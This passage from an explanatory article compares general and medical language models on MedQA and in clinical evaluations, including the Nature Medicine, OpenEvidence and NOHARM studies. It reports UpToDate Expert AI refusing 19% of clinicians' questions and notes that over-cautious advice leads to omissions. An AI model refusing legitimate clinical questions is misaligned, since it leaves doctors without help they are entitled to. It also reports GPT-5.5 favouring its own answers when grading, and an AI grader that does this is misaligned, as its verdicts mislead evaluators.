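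*Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (2024) compares several models' scores with those of real candidates, using 33,929 results from Poland's final medical exam and 4,366 from its dental equivalent. On the medical exam, the stronger models did about as well as a typical medical student or recent graduate. All the models did noticeably worse on the dental exam.

Poland also has exams for doctors qualifying as specialists, which are closer to the usual meaning of "expert" than the USMLE is. The best model scored below the median candidate in over 30% of the specialties. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, scored in the bottom quarter in most specialties and below every human candidate in some, though this may reflect weak Polish as much as weak medical knowledge. Some of the human groups were very small, one with only nine candidates. Even so, the results suggest that a model can match or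 beat typical specialists-in-training in many fields but fall behind them in others, a difference that an average across all of medicine would hide.

### How much do the answer options help?

An exam question also lists four possible answers, while a doctor seeing a patient has to think of the possibilities unaided. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured the difference this makes by giving models the same questions with and without the options. They used 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, a newer set from one of the websites that had supplied MedQA. When the models wrote their own answers, another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether each one meant the same as the answer in the key.

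Average accuracy across 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least about 24 points. The judge seems to have been reliable, since a licensed veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 49.

Some of the drop reflects the change in format rather than missing knowledge, because some exam questions make little sense without their options. A question that asks for the "true statement" about a tooth has many correct answers, but the key contains only one. Similarly, when asked about the marathon runner's ribs without the list, GPT-4 might have named the main muscle involved in exhalation, and the judge would have marked it wrong. Students would also do worse without options, but the study has no human scores for this format. Its results show that a multiple-choice score overstates how often a model can produce the answer unaided, though probably by less than 31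 points.

The two medical models in the study lost the most, with MedGemma 4B falling by 40.0 points and MedGemma 27B by 37.6. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medical training makes models rely more on the answer options. This would fit the earlier evidence that fine-tuning on exam questions partly teaches a model how to take exams. But confirming the pattern would require testing more medical models, because these two belong to the same family, the larger one lost only 0.8 points more than the worst-affected general model, and on MedBullets alone two general models lost more than either.

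Another way to test how a model uses the options is to remove only the correct one. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2025) replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and kept 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice. A model that works out the diagnosis independently should be able to rule out the remaining options, while one that matches the symptoms to the most familiar option will tend to choose a wrong answer.

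All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 lost about 9 points, or 6 questions, while Llama-3.3-70B lost 38 points, or 26 questions. The two models trained to reason before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, lost the least. The new option may be harder for people too, since choosing it means rejecting three plausible diagnoses without seeing a better one. Still, models that score well on the ordinary questions lost very different amounts, so a high MedQA score can come from quite different mixtures of reasoning and recognition.

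Nananukul and Kejriwal also reversed the task by showing each model only the four options and asking it to write the original question. The best models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, produced a matching question 26.8% and 25.9% of the time, and the weakest did so 9.3% of the time.

The accepted reconstructions are weaker evidence of memorization than they first appear. They tested the same knowledge as the original questions but contained, on average, only 18.5% of the original words, with rarer words counting for more. A model can sometimes infer what a question tests from its answer options, just as a reader who sees a list of four muscles can guess that the question is about anatomy.

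The models scored 88.4% on the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% on the rest. Their overall average was 82.3%, so by this measure familiarity added 1.3 points, and some of that gain probably reflects easier questions. The true effect could be larger, because a model may have seen questions it failed to reconstruct. GPT-4 was not among the models tested, but the result makes it less likely that high MedQA scores in general come mostly from memorization.

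### From exam questions to patients

A MedQA question also leaves out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already interviewed the patient, chosen the tests and written up the important findings. In *AgentClinic*, Schmidgall and colleagues turned MedQA cases into simulated consultations in which the model has to do this work itself. One language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient, who knows only the history and symptoms. A third supplies test results when the doctor asks for them, and a fourth compares the final diagnosis with the correct one.

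GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis in 51.6% of these cases, with up to 20 questions or test requests per case. When the limit was 10, its accuracy fell to 25%. Cases built from real hospital records were harder, and it diagnosed 34.0% of them correctly. The simulated consultations have no answer options, which probably explains part of the drop from its MedQA score, as in the experiments without options. GPT-4's accuracy also depended on which model played the patient. It was 52% with GPT-4 in that role and 46% with Mixtral, a weaker model.

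MedQA scores were also a poor guide to which model would do better in the consultations. The newer GPT-4o scored 84.4% on MedQA without examples, compared with 78.9% for the original GPT-4. In the consultations, GPT-4o scored 34.2% and GPT-4 scored 51.6%. Schmidgall and colleagues note that the USMLE itself is a poor predictor of how well medical residents perform, so the weakness is not limited to tests of AI.

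Real people often answer less clearly and completely than simulated patients. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized study of 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read a medical scenario and was asked to name the conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

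When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not act on a model's correct suggestion.

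MedQA could not have revealed this problem, because each question is already a complete summary in medical language. In the study, the models' knowledge often failed to reach the people who needed it. A doctor's expertise includes asking about symptoms a patient forgot to mention, which these chatbots did not do reliably. However, the participants were acting out scenarios, and people who are really ill might describe their symptoms more carefully.

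The most favorable evidence for AI comes from a study that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026. It tested MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates language models to diagnose patients step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) had described an earlier version, in which a language model plays a panel of doctors with different jobs. For example, one keeps a list of likely diagnoses, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.

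In the 2026 study, MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through the same simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's account of the results, MAI-DxO was right on 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and the physicians on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

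The 2026 study is much better evidence of expertise than a MedQA score. It compares the AI with practicing doctors on the same cases, rather than with an exam percentile, and both had to gather the information and produce a diagnosis without a list of options. The 2025 version, in which the physicians scored only 20% on the New England Journal cases, was open to two objections. The physicians had no reference materials, and the cases were rare puzzles that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. In 2026, the physicians could use reference materials, and the emergency cases were closer to everyday practice. The AI's lead on the emergency cases was smaller but still 33 points.

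The physicians were generalists, so the result does not show that MAI-DxO would beat a specialist in the relevant field. Diagnosis is also only part of medical care. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* includes a similar caution about a separate study, published in *Science*, that compared language models with physicians on emergency cases. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey called the study excellent but pointed out that the task was to offer a second opinion on the diagnosis, "not real-time decision-making or patient management". MAI-DxO chose questions and tests as it went along, but its patients were simulated and it did not have to treat them.

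MAI-DxO's results also can't substitute for results from the GPT-4 that Microsoft tested in November 2023, because the newer system uses later models and a procedure designed for diagnosis. The closest comparable result for the original GPT-4 is its score of 51.6% in AgentClinic's simulated consultations. AgentClinic adapted those cases from the same benchmark on which GPT-4 had scored 90.2% with Medprompt.

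## Did medical models regain the lead?

A medical model regained first place on MedQA for a few months in 2024, leading by 12 questions. A general model overtook it that September, and general models also came first in MedQA comparisons in late 2025 and 2026. By then, much of the comparison between medical and general models had shifted from exam questions to the questions doctors ask at work. Medical products that search the research literature have a better claim to the lead on those questions, though the studies disagree.

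### Med-Gemini and its web search

In April 2024, *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu et al.) reported that Med-Gemini, Google's successor to Med-PaLM 2, scored 91.1% on MedQA, 0.9 points above GPT-4 with Medprompt. Med-Gemini held the record, but it was not clearly better because the gap is less than one standard error.

The Med-Gemini model tested on the exam questions started as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the general-purpose model that had competed with GPT-4 on MMLU. Google's researchers thought that Med-PaLM 2 still reasoned poorly, partly because MedQA gives the correct option for each training question but no explanation of how to reach it. They had the model write the missing explanations, some with web search results and some without, and then fine-tuned it on these and on 260 long answers written by experts. Medprompt also uses explanations written by the model, but only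 in the prompt.

Med-Gemini also searches the web while it answers a question:

1. The model writes several chains of thought, each with an answer.
2. If the answers leave too much uncertainty, it writes search queries meant to resolve it.
3. The search results go into the prompt and the model tries again, repeating the cycle if necessary.

The whole system, including search, scored 91.1%. Its 4.6-point gain over Med-PaLM 2 could come from a stronger underlying general model, the new training, or the search. The effects of training and search are hard to separate because the training taught the model how to search. A general model can also search. Med-Gemini's record is therefore weak evidence for medical fine-tuning, even before considering its margin over the previous record.

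### A general model that reasons unprompted

OpenAI released o1-preview, a general-purpose reasoning model, in September 2024. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, rewarding it for good results during training.

Nori and colleagues tested o1-preview in their sequel to the Medprompt paper. With a plain prompt and no examples, the model scored 96.0% on MedQA, answering 62 more questions correctly than Med-Gemini and 74 more than GPT-4 with Medprompt. Both gaps are about five standard errors or more.

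| Question set | GPT-4 Turbo, Medprompt | o1-preview, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 98.2% |
| MedMCQA | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| MMLU medical genetics | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| MMLU anatomy | 89.6% | 93.3% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 95.2% | 97.0% |
| MMLU college biology | 97.9% | 98.6% |
| MMLU college medicine | 89.0% | 90.2% |

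GPT-4 with Medprompt stayed ahead of o1-preview only on the MMLU clinical knowledge test, by about six questions. Several of the other MMLU differences amount to only one or two questions. o1-preview made its large gains on MedQA, MedMCQA and the Japanese exam. It could not have memorized the Japanese exam.

On Step 3 of the paywalled USMLE Self Assessment, o1-preview scored 80.7%, no better than the original GPT-4's 81.3%. It scored over 92% on the other two Steps, so something other than medical knowledge or reasoning may be limiting scores on Step 3.

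Much of Medprompt was unnecessary with o1-preview, although the shuffled vote still helped. Adding five worked examples significantly lowered the model's MedQA score. The researchers suggest that several similar cases may have confused it. Describing the task in more detail helped a little.

The researchers also tested two prompts meant to change how long o1-preview reasoned. One said the user was in an emergency and needed an answer as quickly as possible. The other told the model to take its time and said the user would be very sad if it answered quickly and got the question wrong. The second prompt produced more reasoning, and accuracy tended to rise with the amount of reasoning.

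At October 2024 prices, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of o1-preview's output, twice the price for GPT-4 Turbo. A plain o1-preview run nevertheless cost less than Medprompt's five calls per question with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers give rounded costs for the whole MedQA test at three levels of accuracy:

| Method | MedQA | Cost of the test | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, few-shot | about 88% | about $5 | 0.4 cents |
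| GPT-4o, Medprompt | about 92% | about $50 | 4 cents |
| o1-preview, vote of five | about 96% | about $500 | 39 cents |

Each step adds about 51 correct answers, at a cost of roughly 90 cents per added answer on the first step and almost $9 on the second. Reaching 96% costs less than the last row suggests, because o1-preview scored 96.0% with a plain prompt and no vote. GPT-4o with Medprompt was still a sensible choice for anyone who could accept 92% accuracy.

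### MedQA in late 2026

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran 14 models through four medical question sets in September 2026. They included no Claude or Gemini models, so their results do not cover all the strongest general models. They did include both sizes of Google's MedGemma. These are seven of the 14:

| Model | Type | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | MedBullets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | General | 94.7% | 83.8% | 81.6% | 87.8% |
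| GPT-5.6 Luna | General | 94.7% | 83.8% | 78.0% | 89.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | Medical | 92.0% | 79.7% | 77.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | General | 91.9% | 77.3% | 80.6% | 81.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | General | 91.9% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 77.2% |
| MedGemma 4B | Medical | 85.5% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 69.3% |
| Ministral 8B | General | 77.4% | 69.3% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

MedGemma 27B answered 34 fewer MedQA questions correctly than the two leaders, and it was at least a year older than either of them. The leaders scored no higher than o1-preview had two years earlier, as one would expect on a test with errors in its answer key and scores already close to the maximum.

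Qwen 3.5 9B's result is more surprising. This general model has 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on a hospital's own hardware, yet it scored 5.4 points above Med-PaLM 2 and slightly above GPT-4 with Medprompt. It reasoned at length to do so, using about 5,700 tokens per question across the four sets, roughly three times as many as most of the other models.

The general-purpose Qwen 3.5 9B scored about the same as the medical model MedGemma 27B on MedQA, but trailed it by 5.6 points on MedMCQA and 5.3 on MedBullets. Qwen 3.5 35B is closer to MedGemma in size and performed almost as well. MedGemma answered one more MedQA question correctly and led by less than half a point across all four question sets.

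Other medical models have done less well. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, MedGemma 27B frequently ranked second, but the remaining medical models did no better than several general ones. The study warns against concluding that medical fine-tuning is ineffective, because the models also differed in age, scale and overall ability. GPT-4's win against Med-PaLM 2 was hard to interpret for the same reason.

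### What small medical models are for

Hospitals often cannot send patients' records to an outside company. In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA restricts how they share health information, and Nananukul and Kejriwal argue that clinical teams can often use only a system that runs on the hospital's own computers. A small model with downloadable weights can run there. It also requires no contract with an AI company, which matters most to rural and community hospitals with small budgets and few specialists to consult.

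These are good reasons to want a small model, but not necessarily a medical one, because a hospital can host Qwen 3.5 9B just as easily. Privacy doesn't always rule out the large general models either. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, gives its clinicians a version of GPT that complies with HIPAA.

The argument for medical training is that it can make a model of a given size perform better. MedGemma 4B was the smallest of the 14 models, yet it beat Ministral 8B by 8 points on MedQA. The advantage may be larger with images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the paper on MedGemma, reports that the model surpassed much larger general models on medical image tasks and lost little general ability through its medical training. It also reports that the most expensive model in its comparison had 500 times the computing cost of MedGemma 4B.

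A model that needs little computing power can still be expensive to use. Nananukul and Kejriwal had to use a separate provider for MedGemma, and the 27B version was the most expensive of the 12 models in their cost comparison, at $20.03 for all 3,076 questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus was more accurate and cost $5.92. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a fast general model, cost 84 cents and came within 1.5 points of the best overall score. The savings from a small medical model therefore depend on users running it themselves.

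Combining models does not solve the problem either. A majority vote among 12 models scored 88.0% over the four question sets, while the best single model scored 88.3%. The best possible combination, chosen with hindsight, scored 89.4% but cost about three times as much as the best single model. Votes among the six smaller models never beat the best of the six. When models of different strengths vote, the weaker ones can outvote the strongest.

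### Specialists that look things up

Most doctors encounter medical AI through products such as OpenEvidence, launched in 2022, and UpToDate Expert AI, from the publisher Wolters Kluwer, rather than through a fine-tuned model like Med-PaLM 2. These products combine a language model with retrieval from medical sources and usually cite references in their answers. The companies have not published their full designs, so outsiders don't know which language models the products use or how much medical training, if any, those models had.

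A result for or against these products therefore reflects the whole system, including the search, the choice of sources and how it presents answers, and doesn't show whether medical fine-tuning helps. General models can search too, so the line between specialist and general models is less clear than it was in 2023.

OpenEvidence had announced a perfect score on the USMLE. In December 2025, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues published *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, which they described as the first independent quantitative test of the two products. The team, based mainly at NYU Langone, drew 500 questions at random from MedQA and 500 from HealthBench. HealthBench is a set of health conversations from OpenAI in which the model writes a reply and a grader checks it against a list of points that physicians wrote.

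| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% |

On MedQA, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the two medical products could have been due to chance. The gap on HealthBench was much wider, but OpenAI created that benchmark, its GPT-4.1 model graded the answers, and another OpenAI model came first.

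### The Nature Medicine study

The revised study appeared in Nature Medicine on June 12, 2026. It used newer general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and added a third test with human judges. The general models did better in all three tests, as heise's *Medicine* reported.

For the new test, the NYU team took 100 questions that clinicians had put to the hospital's own GPT system in the course of their work and removed anything that could identify a patient. Twelve US physicians judged the answers without knowing which system had written them. Three of them rated each answer from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. The team also included Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, because any doctor can use it. With six systems, this came to 1,800 ratings. The *Peer Review File* (2026), which Nature Medicine published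 with the study, gives the results:

| System | Average score (of 4) | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 | 1–3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 | 1–3% |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 | 6% |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 | 1–3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 | 19% |

The systems fell into two groups, with no significant differences within either. The three general models formed one group, and two products made for doctors and a free search engine feature formed the other. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the medical products.

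The physicians agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when raters agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, was only 0.10 to 0.20. Most disagreements were between neighboring scores, such as 3 and 4, and these largely average out over 100 questions. The ranking of the two groups is therefore more trustworthy than the score of any single answer.

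The medical products had different weaknesses. OpenEvidence scored lowest for clarity, at 2.84, and the NYU team concluded that its problem was "communication, not knowledge". But in the physicians' notes on low-scoring answers, its most common fault was incomplete clinical content (15 mentions), followed by disorganization (13) and missing safety information (12). The notes were optional and the team sorted them afterwards, so these counts are only a rough guide.

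UpToDate Expert AI's main weakness may have been its refusals. If refusals were scored as 1 on every scale, the answers it did give would have averaged about 3.7, level with the general models. Refusing to answer doesn't help a doctor, but it is different from giving bad advice. The systems did not differ significantly in how often they gave harmful content or made things up.

### Objections and replies

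Nature Medicine's anonymous reviewers had raised most of the serious objections before publication. One thought the original manuscript was too flawed for small revisions to fix. The NYU team responded mainly with the physicians' test.

MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have trained on them. *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak's news report in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, quotes Daniel Nadler, a co-founder of OpenEvidence, calling this an "obvious data contamination issue." The NYU team replied that the 100 clinical questions had never been public and produced the same two groups. This is a good defense of the study's main conclusion, but it doesn't show how much contamination inflated the public scores.

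After the reviewers objected to GPT-4.1 as the only grader, the team switched to a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the same three models the study was testing. One reviewer called this a reasonable fix but said the grading was still circular. The team agreed to treat the physicians' ratings as the primary evidence and HealthBench as supplementary.

The team accessed the general models through an API, a direct connection for software, with web search on. The medical products had no public API, so someone had to type the questions into a website, where hidden instructions and length limits may affect the answers. The team argued that doctors see the website version too. But this meant the study compared medical products as doctors find them with general models in a form that most doctors don't use.

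The answers also came from different dates. The general models' answers were from February 2026, but the team had collected at least some of the medical products' answers to the two public question sets between September and November 2025. For the physicians' test, the team questioned the products again in February, which makes that test the fairer comparison in this respect too.

UpToDate said the sample of questions was limited and others could not reproduce it, because the team had published its scoring guide and some sample questions but not all 100. It also objected that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, told Spichak that overall ratings would favor general models because they are more fluent and conversational. However, the clarity scale asked specifically about clarity for clinicians, and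 readable answers are part of what a doctor wants from such a tool.

OpenEvidence alleged that the researchers had "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and asked the journal for a retraction and a public apology. It said they had asked for access to its API for a competing in-house medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it declined. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, said the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests according to the journal's rules, and made no further comment. The 2025 version had disclosed that Oermann consulted for Google, whose Gemini model later came first with the physicians. OpenEvidence also had a lot at stake. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* put its valuation at $17 billion.

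During the review, the NYU team removed the 2025 version's suggestion that the distinction between clinical and general-purpose models might become "increasingly artificial". It also removed its comparisons of the two types as groups and limited its argument about general models to "particular tasks".

### A second study with the opposite result

Later in June, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found OpenEvidence ahead of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all with web search, on everything they measured. They used 620 questions that physicians had recently put to OpenEvidence. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty saw two answers without the systems' names and said which was better, or that they were about equal.

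The study's main measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons

When physicians compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 for accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45.0% of the time and GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and rated the two equal otherwise. This gave OpenEvidence a win difference of 30.3 points. Against all three general models together, its win difference was 24.7 points for accuracy and 38.8 for the quality of sources. Gemini and Claude had win differences close to zero for accuracy, while GPT-5.5's was −21.1. GPT-5.5 usually gave the shorter answer, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, but OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter.

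OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the physicians. Feng and colleagues, who have no affiliation with the company, fixed the analysis in advance and published the questions, answers and ratings. The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the survey. About half already had an OpenEvidence account and may have recognized the style of its answers. Physicians without an account also preferred OpenEvidence, by 22.6 points on accuracy, so familiarity doesn't explain the result. The low response rate is a more serious concern, because nobody knows how the other 98.8% would have judged the answers.

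Each study took its questions from users of one of the products it compared. The general models did better on questions put to NYU's GPT system, while OpenEvidence did better on questions from its own users. Doctors may well ask the two kinds of system different questions. Feng and colleagues' sample includes many short factual ones, such as what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass, which suit a system built to search the literature.

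The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, though. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, where OpenEvidence had finished last in the NYU team's 2025 version. This time OpenEvidence came first when physicians compared pairs of answers, with a win difference of 14.1 points on accuracy. Newer versions of the systems may explain some of the change, but so may the switch from AI graders to physicians. When Feng and colleagues had the general models repeat the physicians' task, GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers, and its rankings had a slight negative correlation with the physicians'. The models usually agreed with the physicians about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest. These results support the reviewers' doubts about HealthBench scores from AI graders, but they don't affect the judgments of the 12 physicians in the main part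 of the NYU study.

### Harm from wrong and missing advice

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces NOHARM, a benchmark that measures how often a system's advice could seriously injure a patient. It uses 100 real cases in which a physician had written to a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with altered details. For each case, specialists rated a long list of possible actions, such as ordering a urine test or starting a particular antibiotic, by how much good or harm each would do. A system can fail by recommending a harmful action or by leaving out a necessary one.

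The overall score combines precision, the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, with recall, the share of appropriate actions that the system recommends:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A cautious system that recommends very little might have a precision of 90% and a recall of 60%, which gives an F1 of 72%. NOHARM gives more weight to actions with more serious consequences.

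In the first version, from December 2025, a medical system beat the best general model by what one of Nature Medicine's reviewers called "a very narrow margin". The lead was clearer in the expanded version of July 2026, which tested 20 language models and four widely used medical products that use retrieval. The four products had the lowest rates of potentially severe error, with no significant differences among them. As a group, they also had a higher F1 score than the four best general models. Across the systems, advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

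More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so scores depended heavily on thoroughness. Prompts that encouraged complete answers raised the general models' scores and lowered those of the medical products, which suggests that part of the gap came from how much detail each system gives by default. The medical products stayed ahead under every prompt that Wu and colleagues tried. They were also less affected by changes to irrelevant details of a case.

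NOHARM offers some support for the complaint about unequal access in the Nature Medicine study. Every product the researchers could test both ways did worse when they entered a sample of cases by hand than when they used an API. The tests took place at different times, so updates to the products may explain some of the difference.

Adam Rodman, one of NOHARM's senior researchers, told Spichak that the physicians' ratings were among the most compelling parts of the Nature Medicine study, even though the study's result was the reverse of NOHARM's. Rodman uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

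## What does the episode show about how long specialists stay ahead?

Specialist models held the highest published score on MedQA for a little over eight months at most. Their other leads were shorter, but how much shorter depends on which dates are counted, because Google announced one score before publishing the paper, and researchers often took months to find the best way to prompt a general model.

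### Who held the record, and for how long?

These are the main results from late 2022 to 2024:

| Date | System | Type | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Flan-PaLM | Generalist | 67.6% |
| December 2022 | Med-PaLM | Specialist | 67.2% |
| 14 March 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, as announced | Specialist | 85% |
| March 2023 | GPT-4, five plain examples | Generalist | 81.4% |
| April 2023 | GPT-4-base, five plain examples | Generalist | 86.1% |
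| May 2023 | Med-PaLM 2, in Google's paper | Specialist | 86.5% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Generalist | 90.2% |
| April 2024 | Med-Gemini with web search | Specialist | 91.1% |
| September 2024 (release) | o1-preview, plain prompt | Generalist | 96.0% |

Med-PaLM's lead is the most doubtful. It never really led, because its base model, Flan-PaLM, had scored slightly higher. Even if its lead is counted from December 2022, it lasted less than three months, until GPT-4 appeared in March 2023.

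GPT-4 did not take the record in March either. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released it, Matias and Corrado (2023), in *Our latest health AI research updates*, announced that Med-PaLM 2 had scored 85%. The length of Med-PaLM 2's lead depends on the choice of dates:

| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 14 March 2023 | Medprompt, late November 2023 | Over 8 months |
| Paper, May 2023 | Medprompt, late November 2023 | About 6 months |
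| Announcement, 14 March 2023 | GPT-4-base, April 2023 | About 1 month |

Med-PaLM 2 held the record for eight months counting from Google's announcement, which shows when Google had the ability, or six counting from the paper, which let outsiders examine the evidence. But GPT-4-base, a general model, scored 86.1%, above the 85% Google had announced, and held the highest published score until Singhal and colleagues reported 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2 in May. Those last two scores are practically a tie, so a general model had roughly equaled the specialist within about a month of the announcement.

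Med-Gemini led for about four and a half months if its lead ended with the release of o1-preview, or a little over six if it ended when Nori and colleagues published o1-preview's score in November 2024. The lead might have ended sooner, because the same researchers got about 92% from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with Medprompt, slightly above Med-Gemini's 91.1%, though nobody seems to have published that result in August.

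General models did not keep the record for long either. GPT-4 with Medprompt held it for five months before Med-Gemini took it. By the dates in the first table, specialists held the highest published score for about 12 of the 21 months between December 2022 and September 2024. Leads were short for both kinds of model in this period, so a short lead alone is not evidence of a weakness in specialist training.

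### From the pass mark to the expert score

Flan-PaLM passed the 60% mark in December 2022, and GPT-4 with Medprompt passed the 87% expert score about 11 months later. The interval is five months if we count Med-PaLM 2's 86.5% as matching the expert score. Google applied a looser standard and described the 85% it announced in March 2023 as "expert" level.

Older AI systems usually took much longer to cover the range of human ability. The research group AI Impacts has collected several of these histories. Chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner to superhuman play (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020). Crossing the human range took more than 30 years in Go (Grace, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020) and over 33 years in draughts (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*). It took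 about 21 years in StarCraft, a video game in which players command armies (Korzekwa, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020).

Progress was faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a program gets five guesses at what a picture shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses two human standards: a median of 81% among five people who tried the task casually, and 94.9% for the better of two people who had practiced. AI systems passed the first in 2012 and the second in 2015.

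| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 49 years |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 33 years |
| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner | Strong professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |
| MedQA | Pass mark | Expert score | About 11 months |

The MedQA figure covers a much smaller part of the human range than the others, which makes it look more extraordinary beside them. It starts from someone who can pass the USMLE after years in medical school, while a chess beginner may have learned the rules last week. The endpoint is also lower, because 87% is an estimate for a candidate at the 95th percentile, whereas chess and Go programs had to beat the best player in the world. A fairer starting point might be the first MedQA experiments in 2020, when the best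 system scored 36.7%, not far above guessing. Systems took about three years to get from there to the expert score, the same as for ImageNet.

A narrow range can still take a long time to cross. For diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye, the first automatic system was already just below expert level in 1996. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* puts the time to reach expert level at about ten years, but it dates the first system to 1996 and the expert-level one to 2016, which is 20 years. Either way, covering that small distance took at least ten times as long as it did on MedQA.

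Much of the difference probably comes from the period, because language models improved on many tests at once between 2022 and 2025. *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* places models and groups of people on a single scale, on which models passed average human performance in late 2022 and domain experts in 2025. They took two to three years to cover that range, which is wider than the range from pass mark to expert score. Progress on MedQA was fairly fast, but not far out of line with progress on other tests in the same years.

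### Why were the leads so short?

A specialist model depends heavily on the general model it is built on. Medical training can improve that model, but it takes time, while other companies develop the next general model. If this explains the short leads, the starting model should affect scores more than medical training does, and each specialist should be outscored by a model from a newer generation.

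MedQA scores mostly fit the idea that specialist models gain more from a stronger general model than from fine-tuning. Singhal and colleagues tested three sizes of Flan-PaLM with five plain examples, and scores rose from 35.4% at 8 billion parameters to 46.1% at 62 billion and 60.3% at 540 billion. By comparison, Saab and colleagues found that fine-tuning Med-Gemini on its own explanations added 3.2 points. Google's best MedQA score also rose each time it moved to a new general model, from PaLM to PaLM 2 to Gemini.

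Med-Gemini is the clearest case of a specialist losing to a newer generation of general model. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023 and Med-Gemini in late April 2024, and OpenAI released o1-preview less than five months after that. About half the time between Gemini Ultra and o1-preview had passed before Med-Gemini appeared. Med-PaLM also lost to a newer generation, in the form of GPT-4. Med-PaLM 2 fits the pattern less well, because GPT-4 came out on the day Google announced Med-PaLM 2. Microsoft may have used a newer version of GPT-4 in November, but the update probably accounts for only about three points.

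Slow progress in prompting better explains how long Med-PaLM 2 stayed ahead. GPT-4 and nearly all the techniques in Medprompt were available throughout that time, but nobody had published a prompt that combined them. If that is right, GPT-4 took the record in November because Microsoft's researchers had by then done the work of combining them, not because a new model had made it possible.

This doesn't explain the other two changes. GPT-4 beat Med-PaLM with five plain examples in its prompt, and o1-preview beat Med-Gemini with none. Nori and colleagues had already written in their March 2023 paper that "the effort needed to obtain great performance drops dramatically with each model generation". Codex had needed 100 runs per question to pass, while GPT-4 passed easily with one.

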